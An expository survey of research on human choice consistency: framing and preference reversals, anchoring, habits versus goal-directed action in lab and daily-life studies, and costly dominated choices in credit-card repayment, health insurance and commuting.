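The best-known framing experiment also changes only the description of the outcomes. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes.

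- One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme got 72% of the votes.
- The other group read that under the first programme 400 people would die, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The first programme got 22%.

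Each student saw only one version, so the experiment didn't show any individual student choosing inconsistently. But the two shares are 50 percentage points apart, so if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

In the Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with over 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half as large as the original. David Mandel (2014) objected that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case the two versions describe different outcomes. The effect disappeared in his data when he wrote "exactly 200". But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) also removed the ambiguity and still found the effect, so the ambiguity explains at most part of it.

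No utility function over numbers of survivors can account for such answers. Adding the wording to the description of each outcome would allow one to, but then any pair of answers would fit some utility function.

### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

The wording can also change what kind of answer a person has to give. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs of bets like this one:

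- The safer bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The bolder bet has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

In one experiment, 173 students were given pairs of bets and chose between the safer and the bolder bet in each pair. In one pair, both bets paid about $3.85 on average. The students later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it, and 127 of them put a higher price on the bolder bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

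The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that this result had nothing to do with economics. They paid people according to their answers and tested many other explanations, but the reversals persisted. When people chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time with no money at stake, and 70% of the time with real money at stake.

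A person who does this seems to prefer the safer bet to the bolder one, the bolder one to some sum of money, and that sum to the safer bet. But her preferences may not be cyclic if she asks more for the bolder bet than it is worth to her. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested these two explanations in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). They picked a sum between a person's two prices, say $5 when she had asked $7 for the bolder bet and $4 for the safer one, and offered her a choice between $5 and each bet. If she prefers the bolder bet to $5 and $5 to the safer bet, her choices are cyclic. If she takes $5 over the bolder bet, she overpriced it. About a tenth of the reversals were cyclic, and about two thirds came only from overpricing the bolder bet. People seem to give the $16 prize too much weight when they have to name a sum of money.

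An experimenter can also use these reversals to run the money pump on real people. He sells a participant the riskier bet for $7, lets her swap it for the safer one, and buys that back for $4. She is then $3 poorer and holds neither bet. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu did this in 1990, most people stopped reversing after a few rounds. James Cox and David Grether found in 1996 that reversals also faded over repeated auctions. Practice can therefore remove this failure, at least when each mistake costs money and people see the loss straight away, but few decisions outside a laboratory give people that kind of practice.

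### An arbitrary start and sensible steps

In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that people often have no settled value for a product until somebody asks. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two wines and a box of chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would pay it for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to real purchases.

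The digits affected the students' offers, though they had nothing to do with the products. Students with numbers in the highest fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. In another experiment, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those whose first question mentioned 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those whose first question mentioned 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises.

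An arbitrary starting value can produce orderly choices. Suppose a man has no idea what a bottle of wine is worth to him, and after seeing a low number he settles on $10. He then values a second bottle at half as much as the first. He buys two bottles if the price is $5 or less each, and one if it is above $5 but no more than $10. Had he seen a high number and started from $30, he would buy two at $15 or less and one at anything above that up to $30. An economist who observed only one of these cases would see him buy less as the price rises, and his purchases would pass GARP.

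The contradiction appears only across days. On the low day he buys nothing at $11 a bottle, but on the high day he buys two at $13, which violates GARP if his income and the other prices stay the same. Someone can therefore score high on a test within one session even though his spending depends on a number he happened to see beforehand.

How often this happens is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found weak effects or none when they tested anchors on ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. In *Anchoring in Economics* (2021), Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides combined the available studies and still found a moderate effect on average. So irrelevant numbers can probably shift what people will pay, but the threefold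 gap between keyboard buyers is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. The effect should be weaker for things people buy often, since they can remember what they paid last time.

### Showing people their own contradictions

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, gave answers that violated the theory when he first saw Allais's problem. After thinking it over, he changed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people would do the same, their violations of the axioms are mistakes by their own standards.

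*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested this in a three-stage experiment with 110 people, most of them students at Ohio State University.

1. People saw six rules, drawn with coloured circles in place of lotteries, and decided for each whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance were among them. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as "if A beats B and B beats C, then C beats A".
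2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules.
3. They saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave things as they were.

In one conflict, a person chose a 20% chance of $10 from a menu that also offered a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. Without the $7 lottery, which nobody wanted, the same person chose the 40% chance of $6.

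About 85% of people accepted each rule, and only about 10% accepted its opposite, so they were not just agreeing to whatever they saw. But they did not follow the rules they accepted any more often than the ones they declined. They broke accepted rules in 30% of the relevant questions and declined rules in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and kept both in 37%.

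The 47% is an average over six rules, and Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) show in *Reconsidering mistakes* that results differ widely between the rules. They compared how often people changed their choices to fit a real rule with how often they did so to fit its opposite. If people revise merely because a screen points out a conflict, the two rates should be similar. The rate was clearly higher for the real rule only with transitivity and the rule about removing unwanted options. Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for the second rule with 451 new participants, although the effect was smaller.

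For the other four rules, including independence and dominance, they found no reliable difference. For most of these rules the evidence is weak, because very few people accepted the opposite rule. It is stronger for independence, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested separately in a larger online experiment. People there changed 31% of the conflicting choices to fit the axiom and 31% to fit its opposite. Bayle and colleagues also cite Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse, who found that people kept violating independence after being given Savage's arguments for it, as Slovic and Tversky had found in 1974.

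Reflection therefore reduces much the same failures as practice. In the Bonn study, too, people improved most on transitivity and on ignoring removed options, and much less on independence. This is likely because, as Bayle and colleagues suggest, people can easily check their own choices against the first two rules, while independence requires working out what happens when two lotteries are mixed with a third. If so, some people keep breaking independence because they can't see the conflict even when it is shown to them. Others may see it and disagree with the axiom, as Allais did. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on this question since 2010 and says their methods involve some "education" or "preaching", so it is hard to say how many people belong in each group.

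### How noise can look like a taste for certainty

People may sometimes breach independence without misunderstanding the axiom or disagreeing with it. The common ratio effect is related to Allais's pair of choices. In 1979, 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both chances by four, only 35% preferred the 25% chance of 3,000 to the 20% chance of 4,000. Dividing both chances by the same number cannot change an expected utility maximiser's preference.

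Dividing the chances in both options by four can make a person mistakenly choose the option they like less more often, because it also divides the gap in expected utility by four, and such mistakes are more frequent when the gap is small. If the gap in the first choice equals one standard deviation of the random disturbance, the person takes the certain 3,000 84% of the time. In the second choice the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, and the person takes the chance of 3,000 only 60% of the time. Many such people together would show a common ratio effect of 24 percentage points, even though each of them prefers the safer option in both choices.

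In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen, Ted O'Donoghue and colleagues looked for a measure that this kind of noise would not distort. They asked people how large the riskier prize would have to be to make the two options equally attractive, once with the full chances and once with reduced chances. Under expected utility, the two answers should agree. Noise will raise or lower each answer, but it should not make one systematically larger than the other. They found no systematic difference among 900 people online. They then gave the same people ordinary choices and showed that noise could produce a common ratio effect among people whose valuations gave no sign of one.

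But noise of this kind can explain only part of the fall. If the disturbance follows a normal distribution and is equally large in both choices, it could not reduce the share choosing 3,000 from 80% to below about 55%, no matter how much people's tastes differ. In 1979 the share fell to 35%. Such noise can therefore account for at most about 25 of those 45 percentage points, so either the errors were of some other kind or many of those participants did give extra weight to certainty.

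## Acting for a goal and acting from habit

A man who buys a lemonade from the same machine every afternoon chooses consistently, but his consistency doesn't show whether he buys the drink because he wants it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) gives two conditions for an action to count as goal-directed. The person must know that the action brings about the outcome, and must take account of what the outcome is worth to them now.

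We can test each condition separately. If we tell the man that the machine is empty and he still puts his coin in, his action doesn't depend on believing that it will get him a drink. If we give him a litre of lemonade first and he still buys another, it doesn't depend on wanting one, and psychologists would call it a habit. (He may of course be buying it for later, a possibility that has caused researchers a good deal of trouble.)

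### Rats that keep pressing the lever

Giving the man lemonade first is a form of outcome devaluation, the standard test for goal-directed action. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed it with rats. It has three steps.

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
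3. Put the rat back with the lever, deliver no pellets, and count how often it presses.

The last step has to happen without pellets. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat could learn during this step that pressing now leads to something nasty, and stop for that reason. Without them, it can press less only by combining two things it already knows: that the lever brings pellets and that it no longer wants them.

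After moderate training, rats press less for food they don't want, but after a great deal of training they keep pressing. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a link between the surroundings and the action, until the surroundings alone can trigger it. But the effect of long training depends on the set-up. According to de Wit and colleagues, rats that can choose between two actions during training stay goal-directed however long it lasts. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) also cites several recent failures to reproduce the original result in rodents.

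### Slips of action

With people, an experimenter can devalue an outcome just by telling them that it has lost its value. The most common test of this kind is the slips-of-action task. In the version in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016), a player sees a closed box with a flamingo on the front. If she presses the right-hand key, the box opens to show a donkey and she earns points, but if she presses the left-hand key, the box is empty. Over 96 rounds, she learns which key to press for six such boxes.

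Next, a screen shows the six animals from inside the boxes for five seconds, with crosses over two of them, such as the donkey and the cow. Opening a box with either of these animals now loses points. Closed boxes then appear one at a time, for a second each, and the player has to open the good ones and leave the others alone. When the flamingo box comes up, she can hold back only if she remembers that it contains the donkey and that the donkey has a cross. If she opens it anyway, the researchers count a slip.

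Psychologists at the University of Amsterdam gave about 40 people a version of the game with fruit. The players pressed for 81% of the boxes with valuable contents and 31% of those with devalued contents, so they mostly acted on the value of the outcome but often slipped. Habit can't explain all the slips. In a control test, the researchers put the crosses on the pictures outside the boxes, so that players no longer had to think about the contents. The players still pressed for 18% of the boxes they should have left alone. Haste, or forgetting which pictures had crosses, could therefore account for more than half of the slips.

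The others are hard to interpret because of a flaw that *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* describes. During training, every box contains something worth points, so a player needs to learn only "flamingo, press right". If she never noticed the donkey, she will fail the later test because she doesn't know what is in the box, even if she has formed no habit. The revised task deals with this by making only half the outcomes valuable during training, which gives players a reason to notice them.

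### Planning, or repeating what paid

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed another popular task, the two-step task, to separate planning from repeating whatever earned a reward last time. It does not involve devaluing a reward.

In each round, a player first chooses left or right. Left takes her to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. On either screen she chooses again, between two options that may each give a reward. The chances of a reward drift slowly over the session, so she has to keep learning.

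Suppose she chooses left, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. Someone who repeats rewarded choices will go left again. A planner reasons that blue has turned out to be good and that right is the better way to get there. If *P* and *B* are her estimates of what the pink and blue screens are worth, then

value of left = 0.7·*P* + 0.3·*B*
value of right = 0.3·*P* + 0.7·*B*

If the win raises *B* by 1, it raises the value of left by 0.3 and the value of right by 0.7, so a planner becomes more likely to switch.

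| After choosing left | Someone who repeats rewarded choices leans towards | A planner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Pink screen (common), reward | Left | Left |
| Pink screen (common), no reward | Right | Right |
| Blue screen (rare), reward | Left | Right |
| Blue screen (rare), no reward | Right | Left |

Only rounds with a rare transition show whether someone is planning or repeating rewarded choices. As *Active inference and the two-step task* explains, researchers look at how often people repeat their first choice in each case, and also fit mathematical models to the whole sequence of choices. They call planning "model-based", because it uses a model of how the choices lead to the screens, and repeating rewarded choices "model-free".

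People usually show a mixture of planning and habit in the two-step task, but this may reflect the task more than how they normally make decisions. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that planning brought little extra reward in the original version. People may also misunderstand the rules. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* reports that people mostly planned in an earlier experiment in which a story about magic carpets explained every part of the task. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, neither patients with brain damage nor healthy people showed any sign of planning in the two-step task, although a board game called Four-in-a-Row revealed differences in how far ahead they looked. A person who fails to plan in the two-step task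 may therefore still plan well elsewhere.

### How well the measures agree

Many researchers have treated model-free choice as a form of habit. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, for instance, describes model-free systems in the brain as reinforcing rewarded actions and creating habits. If that is right, people who rely on model-free choice in the two-step task should also make more slips of action.

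Sjoerds and colleagues gave both tasks to 28 people. Those who planned more in the two-step task were somewhat better at withholding responses that led to devalued outcomes, but model-free choice was unrelated to slips. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* added a devaluation stage to the two-step task and also found that people who planned more were more sensitive to devaluation, while model-free learning made no difference.

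The two tasks' measures of planning are therefore somewhat correlated, but their measures of habit are not. Sjoerds and colleagues found that the planning measures shared little variation, and that differences in abilities such as visual short-term memory seemed to explain at least part of what they shared. This makes sense, since a player with a poor memory will forget both which screen follows which choice and what was in the flamingo box. A person who makes many slips may have strong habits, but may equally have ordinary habits and trouble remembering the outcomes.

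### Looking for human habits in the laboratory

More practice ought to make a habit stronger. For a long time, only one experiment, by Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty (2009), had used a devaluation test to show this in people. They had 31 people press keys for either one day or three to earn two kinds of snack, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they'd had enough. Afterwards, people with one day's practice pressed less for that snack, while those with three days' practice kept pressing for it.

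De Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to produce such an effect. In two experiments people pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks or a loud noise, in another they did a slips-of-action task, and the last two repeated the snack experiment. In the final one, people trained for three days pressed about 11,400 times and those trained for one day about 2,100 times, but both groups cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent. A group of laboratories led by Eva Pool also failed to reproduce the result, as did Rani Gera and colleagues, who scanned people's brains as Tricomi had done.

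Pool and Gera's teams found that most people in both of their groups hardly changed their pressing after eating the snack. They suggested that a single day had already made the pressing a habit, so further practice could have no visible effect. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the snack. They could take their winnings home and eat them later, just as the man at the machine could save his lemonade.

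To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues repeated the experiment with 107 students and money in place of food. After training, one of the two outcomes became a loss, which nobody would want to save for later. More practice again did not make people less sensitive to the change. Of those with three days' practice, 77% clearly adjusted their pressing, compared with 56% of those with one day's. The people who adjusted least also rated the losing outcome as less unpleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions.

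The earlier data support the same conclusion, but weakly. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed them, the correlation between how far a snack had lost its appeal and how far a person cut back was 0.20 in Pool's data and about 0.28 in Gera's. Correlations of that size leave most of the differences between people unexplained, though a single rating of a snack is a crude measure and would make the relationship look weaker than it is. Their evidence shows that continued pressing doesn't prove habit, but some of the pressing may still have been habitual.

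Experiments that use time pressure have given clearer results. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people which key to press for each of four symbols, then swapped two of the keys. People who had practised for days pressed the old key by mistake more often than people who had practised once, but only when they had to answer very quickly. With a little more time, they pressed the right key.

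Rafei and colleagues asked whether hurrying people would also make them act from habit in a devaluation test. Two groups of just under 30 people did 1,440 rounds of the same training over six days. In the final test, they had to respond exactly when a tone sounded, between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after the picture appeared.

- One group learned that two of the four correct responses had switched. With less than half a second to prepare, they were right on 64% of the switched pictures and 89% of the unchanged ones. With more than 1.1 seconds, the gap shrank from 25 percentage points to about 8.
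- The other group learned that one kind of outcome was now worthless. They held back on about 83% of the pictures that led to it even with less than half a second, and extra time didn't help them do better.

The experiment had no group with little practice, so it can't show that six days of training caused the errors. It does suggest that the two tests measure different things. In the switching test, the outcome keeps its value and only the action that earns it changes. A person who presses the old key still wants the points but makes the old response before she can apply the new rule. This is evidence of habit in the sense that the picture triggers the action, but not that people keep working for things they no longer want. The devaluation group appeared to do so, but much of that may have been ignorance, since people's knowledge of which picture led to which outcome fell from 93% to 79%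 over the week.

Researchers have shown fast, well-practised responses in people, but have not reliably shown that practice makes people indifferent to outcomes, perhaps partly because the training is too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254, so three days of key-pressing may not create a habit as strong as one formed over years of making coffee.

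### Starting from habit and carrying on from habit

Studies of daily life don't face that problem, but they rely on what people report. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) had people record every hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. They counted behaviour as habitual if a person did it almost every day in the same setting, which is the source of the common estimate that nearly half of what people do is habit. People's minds were more often on something else during this behaviour. Still, frequency is only a rough guide to habit, because people can do something almost every day in the same place and still pay attention to it, as a nurse should when she checks the same patient's dose every morning.

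In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing, how far it was habitual and whether they had intended it. They also distinguished starting a behaviour from habit and carrying it out from habit, which earlier estimates had combined. For example, a woman starts driving to work from habit if finishing her coffee at eight o'clock prompts her to go to the car without considering the train. She carries out the drive from habit if she changes gear and takes the usual turnings without thinking about them. She can do either without the other. On the morning of a rail strike, she may think hard before deciding to drive, and then drive as automatically as ever.

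People started 65% of the behaviours from habit and carried out 88% habitually. The 65% is more relevant to whether they were pursuing goals, because it measures how often habit prompted the action. The 88% has little bearing on this, since people who have learned to drive, type or chop onions do so largely without thinking, even when they have just chosen to do it.

Exercise was an exception: people were more likely to start it from habit but less likely to carry it out that way. Someone may go for a run every Tuesday without having to decide to, but still need to make an effort to get up a hill. Other research suggests that this applies to demanding activities in general: people use fewer self-control strategies for simple activities when they start them from habit, but about as many for very complex activities whether or not they start them from habit.

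### Habitual and intended

People also described 76% of their behaviours as in line with their intentions. According to CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025), 46% were both habitual and intended. If that 46% is a share of all behaviours, and "habitual" means started from habit, we can work out the other combinations.

| | Intended | Not intended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
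| Started from habit | 46% | 19% | 65% |
| Not started from habit | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

The university presents the 46% as evidence that habits and intentions overlap. But the totals for habit and intention are so high that at least 41% of behaviours had to be both, and about 49% would have been both if habit and intention were unrelated. People intended most of what they started from habit (71%), but they intended a larger share of their other behaviour (86%).

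Only 19% of behaviours were habitual and unintended, so the 65% doesn't show that people act without goals two thirds of the time. Even the unintended habits need not have gone against anything the person wanted. Someone who hums while washing up, for example, hasn't formed an intention to hum but has no reason to stop.

### Swapping the covers on people's keys

The Amsterdam psychologists who used the fruit version of the slips-of-action task also tested for slips when people unlocked their front doors. They gave participants two coloured key covers, one for their house key and one for a similarly shaped dummy key on the same ring. After three or six weeks, participants swapped the covers, so that the colour they had learned to reach for was now on the wrong key. At the start and end of the learning period, and for four days after the swap, participants recorded how many mistakes they made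 each time they came home, how much time and effort it took to find the key, and how much attention they paid.

During the learning period, people came to pay less attention to choosing the key. After the swap, they reported making more mistakes and needing more effort and time. Three weeks of practice was enough to produce this effect, which was no larger in the six-week group.

Performance with the fruit boxes in the laboratory had no clear relation to mistakes, time and effort at the door (a correlation of 0.12). If some people were generally more habitual than others, those who made many slips with the boxes should also have had more trouble with their keys. People who did worse with the boxes did have to concentrate more after the swap (a correlation of −0.39). The psychologists suggest that these people were worse at goal-directed control and made up for it by concentrating. That is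 plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and with only 38 people the finding needs repeating.

Reaching for the wrong door key is also the same kind of slip as pressing the old key after Hardwick's swap. Everyone at the door still wanted to get in. Out of habit, they used an outdated means to that goal, and when the key didn't turn, they tried the other one.

### Whether people know why they acted

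These daily-life figures all depend on people being able to tell habit from intention in their own behaviour. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, give reason to doubt that they can. They tracked the coffee drinking of 112 American students in daily life, and tested 809 adults online to see when they would help. In both cases, habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did. But people emphasised the inner states when they explained their behaviour, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy, and even when they were explaining what someone else had done.

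The participants may not have been as wrong as this suggests, because a habit can predict an action without causing it. A student who loves coffee will drink it every day and develop a strong habit, which will then predict her next cup better than her mood that morning does. "Because I like it" may still be a good explanation of why she drinks coffee. The result is more troubling for people who explain a particular cup by how they felt at the time.

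If Mazar and Wood are right, people overlook some habits and believe they acted for reasons, so the true share of habitual behaviour could be above 65% and the true share of intended behaviour below 76%. But people may also overreport habit, saying they acted without thinking because they have forgotten a brief decision or because the action felt easy. In the last of de Wit and colleagues' experiments, the group with three days' practice agreed more strongly than the one-day group that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". Yet both groups responded to the change in the snack's value in the same way, which suggests that an action can feel automatic and still depend on its outcome.

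### Habits that serve goals

A habit can also serve a goal that the person chose earlier. Someone who wants healthy teeth may decide once to brush them every night, and afterwards the sight of the bathroom is enough to prompt her. She still wants healthy teeth, but the habit saves her the effort of deciding each time.

In three experience-sampling studies, which questioned people repeatedly during their daily lives, people made more progress on their goals when they acted on helpful habits, over and above what they achieved by deliberate effort. Planning helped indirectly, because people who planned more put themselves in situations that triggered these habits and so acted on them more. A woman who packs her gym bag the night before is acting for a goal, even if she goes to the gym in the morning only because she sees the bag by the door.

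We can't tell from watching her go to the gym whether the habit still serves a goal. As long as the outcome is worth having, a habit and a goal-directed action look the same. To tell them apart, we have to see what happens when the outcome loses its value, and there is little evidence of this from everyday life. The best example that de Wit and colleagues cite is an experiment with stale popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of the stale popcorn there than people without one, but the habit made no such difference in a meeting room. So being in the cinema could trigger eating even when the popcorn no longer tasted good.

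Whether a person seems to act from habit or for a goal also depends on how long we watch. Suppose a man takes a tablet with breakfast every day, and on Monday his doctor tells him that he no longer needs it. On Tuesday he swallows one before he remembers, so he puts the packet away, and on Wednesday he eats breakfast without taking one. His action on Tuesday fails the devaluation test, because he took the tablet after it had lost its value. Over the week he passes, because he noticed the mistake and removed its cause. Laboratory tests usually last a few minutes and give no feedback, so they can detect the lapse but not the correction. They measure how quickly a person's actions adjust to a change in value, and someone who adjusts slowly can still run her life according to her goals.

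## Everyday tasks in which the best choice is known

Someone can pass a consistency test while doing badly by her own standards, and an observer who doesn't know those standards can't tell. The observer doesn't need to know them when one option is better for any plausible goal. For example, if a woman pays more than she needs to every month for years and gets nothing in return, neither unusual tastes nor a momentary lapse can explain it.

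Economists call an option dominated if another available option would leave the person at least as well off whatever happens, and better off in some cases. Few real decisions include a dominated option. For instance, whether a fixed-rate mortgage beats a variable one depends on how interest rates move and how much risk the borrower will accept. Repaying two credit cards is simpler, because once a borrower has decided how much to repay this month, she only has to divide it between the cards.

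### What it costs to split a repayment

Suppose she owes £2,000 on each card. One charges 2% interest a month and the other 1.5%. She buys nothing more with them. At the end of every month she repays £200 in total, at least £40 of which must go to each card.

| Owed after a year | £100 a month to each card | £160 to the dearer card, £40 to the cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| On the dearer card | £1,195.27 | £390.55 |
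| On the cheaper card | £1,087.12 | £1,869.59 |
| Total | £2,282.39 | £2,260.14 |

She pays £2,400 either way, but if she splits it evenly between the cards, she ends the year owing £22.25 more. Each pound she pays towards the higher-rate card instead of the lower-rate one saves her half a penny in every month that follows.

Keeping room on the cheaper card in case she has to borrow again is no reason to split. If she needs another £800, she can put it on the cheaper card after splitting, or on the dearer card after paying that one down. Either way, she ends up with about £1,190 on the dearer card and £1,880 on the cheaper one, but she owes £22.25 more if she split.

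### How British cardholders repay

*How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?* (Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues, 2018) looked for such losses in the records of 1.4 million cardholders from 2013 and 2014. The main analysis covers people who had debt on exactly two cards in the data and some choice about how to divide their payment between them. The annual interest rates on the two cards differed by 6.3 percentage points on average.

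To minimise interest, these people should have put 97.1% of the money above their minimum payments towards the card with the higher interest rate. They put 51.5% towards it, about what one would expect if they had ignored interest rates. At least 85% of them should have put all the extra money towards that card, but only about 10% did.

The average loss was £65 a year for people with two cards and £248 for people with five. The loss is the difference between the interest people paid and what they would have paid if they could have immediately moved their debts to their cheapest cards, up to the credit limits. It therefore includes the effects of earlier purchases and repayments. When Gathergood and colleagues added the two-card holders they had left out, many of whom had no debt, the two-card average fell to about a third of its original value.

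People with more at stake divided their money no better. The share that went to the wrong card was no smaller when the gap in interest rates exceeded 15 percentage points, or when people repaid as much as £800 in a month. So although £65 may be too little to be worth a few minutes' thought, the effort of thinking can't explain why people with a lot to lose also divided their money badly. Nobody assigned these stakes at random, however, so we can't conclude that a person with little to lose would go on splitting if she had a lot to lose.

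The data also count against several other explanations:

- People did no better as they gained experience with a new card, at least over the first ten months or so.
- They did no better when the two payments fell due close together, so the trouble of coordinating dates was not the cause.
- Careful people might have cleared their dearer card and so dropped out of the analysis. But among people with debt on only one of their two cards, 62% had it on the dearer one.

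Gathergood and colleagues found that most people split their payments roughly in proportion to their balances. Someone who owes £3,000 on one card and £1,000 on the other tends to put three quarters of her payment towards the first. This rule accounts for more than half of the predictable variation in repayments, while minimising interest accounts for less than a quarter on most measures. People may rely on balances because statements show them prominently and in pounds, the same unit as the payment. In a follow-up, *How Do Americans Repay Their Debt?* (2019), Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues found the same pattern in the United States, but their data did not include interest rates, so they could not measure how much extra interest people paid.

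### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

A cautious person may sensibly pay for more insurance cover, but some extra cover is a dominated option because it costs more than it can ever pay out. The deductible is the part of a year's medical bills that a patient pays before the insurer pays anything. Suppose one plan costs $1,000 a year with a $1,000 deductible, another costs $1,600 with a $500 deductible, and both insurers pay everything above the deductible. The second plan costs $600 more and saves the patient at most $500, so it leaves the patient worse off however large the bills are.

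| | $1,000 deductible | $500 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost in a year with no medical bills | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Total cost in a year with large medical bills | $2,000 | $2,100 |

The plan with the lower deductible costs between $100 and $600 more, however ill she gets.

*Choose to Lose* (2017), by Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor, examined the health insurance choices of 23,894 employees at an American company. The company offered a large menu of plans that differed only in price and in how they split costs between insurer and patient. It priced them so that nearly every plan with a lower deductible would cost an employee more than another plan on the menu, however much care the employee used. Most employees chose one of these more expensive plans, and they overspent by an amount equal to 24% of their premiums. Most of them did not switch to a better plan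 the following year.

No attitude to risk or expectation about one's health can justify such a choice. Bhargava and colleagues then gave people hypothetical choices to find out what explains it. Many people didn't understand how the insurance worked. Neither the length of the menu nor a considered dislike of deductibles was the main cause.

Someone with no savings might still prefer a higher premium, taken from her pay in small amounts, to a sudden bill for $1,000. Employees on low incomes chose dominated plans more often, which fits this explanation but also fits a poorer understanding of insurance. But in the example, even in her worst year, she could borrow the extra $500 for a year at 20% interest and be no worse off than with the lower deductible. So lack of cash justifies choosing the dominated plan only for people who can't borrow on terms like these.

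The same problem exists at other companies. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, studied firms that offer both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. They estimate that at roughly half of these firms, the high-deductible plan is financially better across a wide range of medical needs, typically saving over $500 a year. They suggest that employers create the problem unintentionally by passing on to employees the difference in average cost between the two plans. If sicker people tend to choose low deductibles, those plans will cost more per member, even if the extra cover is worth little.

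People who choose dominated health plans may also make other expensive choices. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses four years of records and a survey from a large public university to investigate whether these employees also save too little to collect their employer's full pension contribution. Such a link would suggest that they have difficulty with financial decisions in general, whereas consistency scores did not carry over from tokens to groceries.

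### A strike on the London Underground

Commuters may also miss the best route because they have never tried it. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. Every usual route was open again by 7 February. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) examined whether commuters went back to their usual routes.

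Larcom and colleagues used travel-card records for 18,113 people who had travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day over four weeks, and on at least one strike day. Of these, 6,946 had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Within this group, people who left their usual route during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have switched routes by the end of the period than people who hadn't. Since the old route was available again, the researchers infer that these people had found a better one.

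The 5.4-point figure may be too high because it could include people who changed their route for good for other reasons, such as starting a new job that week. Larcom and colleagues also compared people whose usual station had closed with people whose station had stayed open, which avoids most of this problem because commuters don't decide which stations close. That difference was 2.6 points, which is probably too low. A closure in the middle of a journey could also force people whose own station was open to find another route, and the records show only where people entered and left. The true effect may well lie between the two figures.

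The strike more likely changed commuters' routes by giving them information than by creating new habits. Two days is very little time to form a habit, and some commuters alternated between the old route and the new one before settling, which suggests they were comparing the two. The Underground map distorts distances, and the correlation between distances on the map and on the ground is only 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to ride between them. The strike had a larger effect on people who lived where the map is more distorted.

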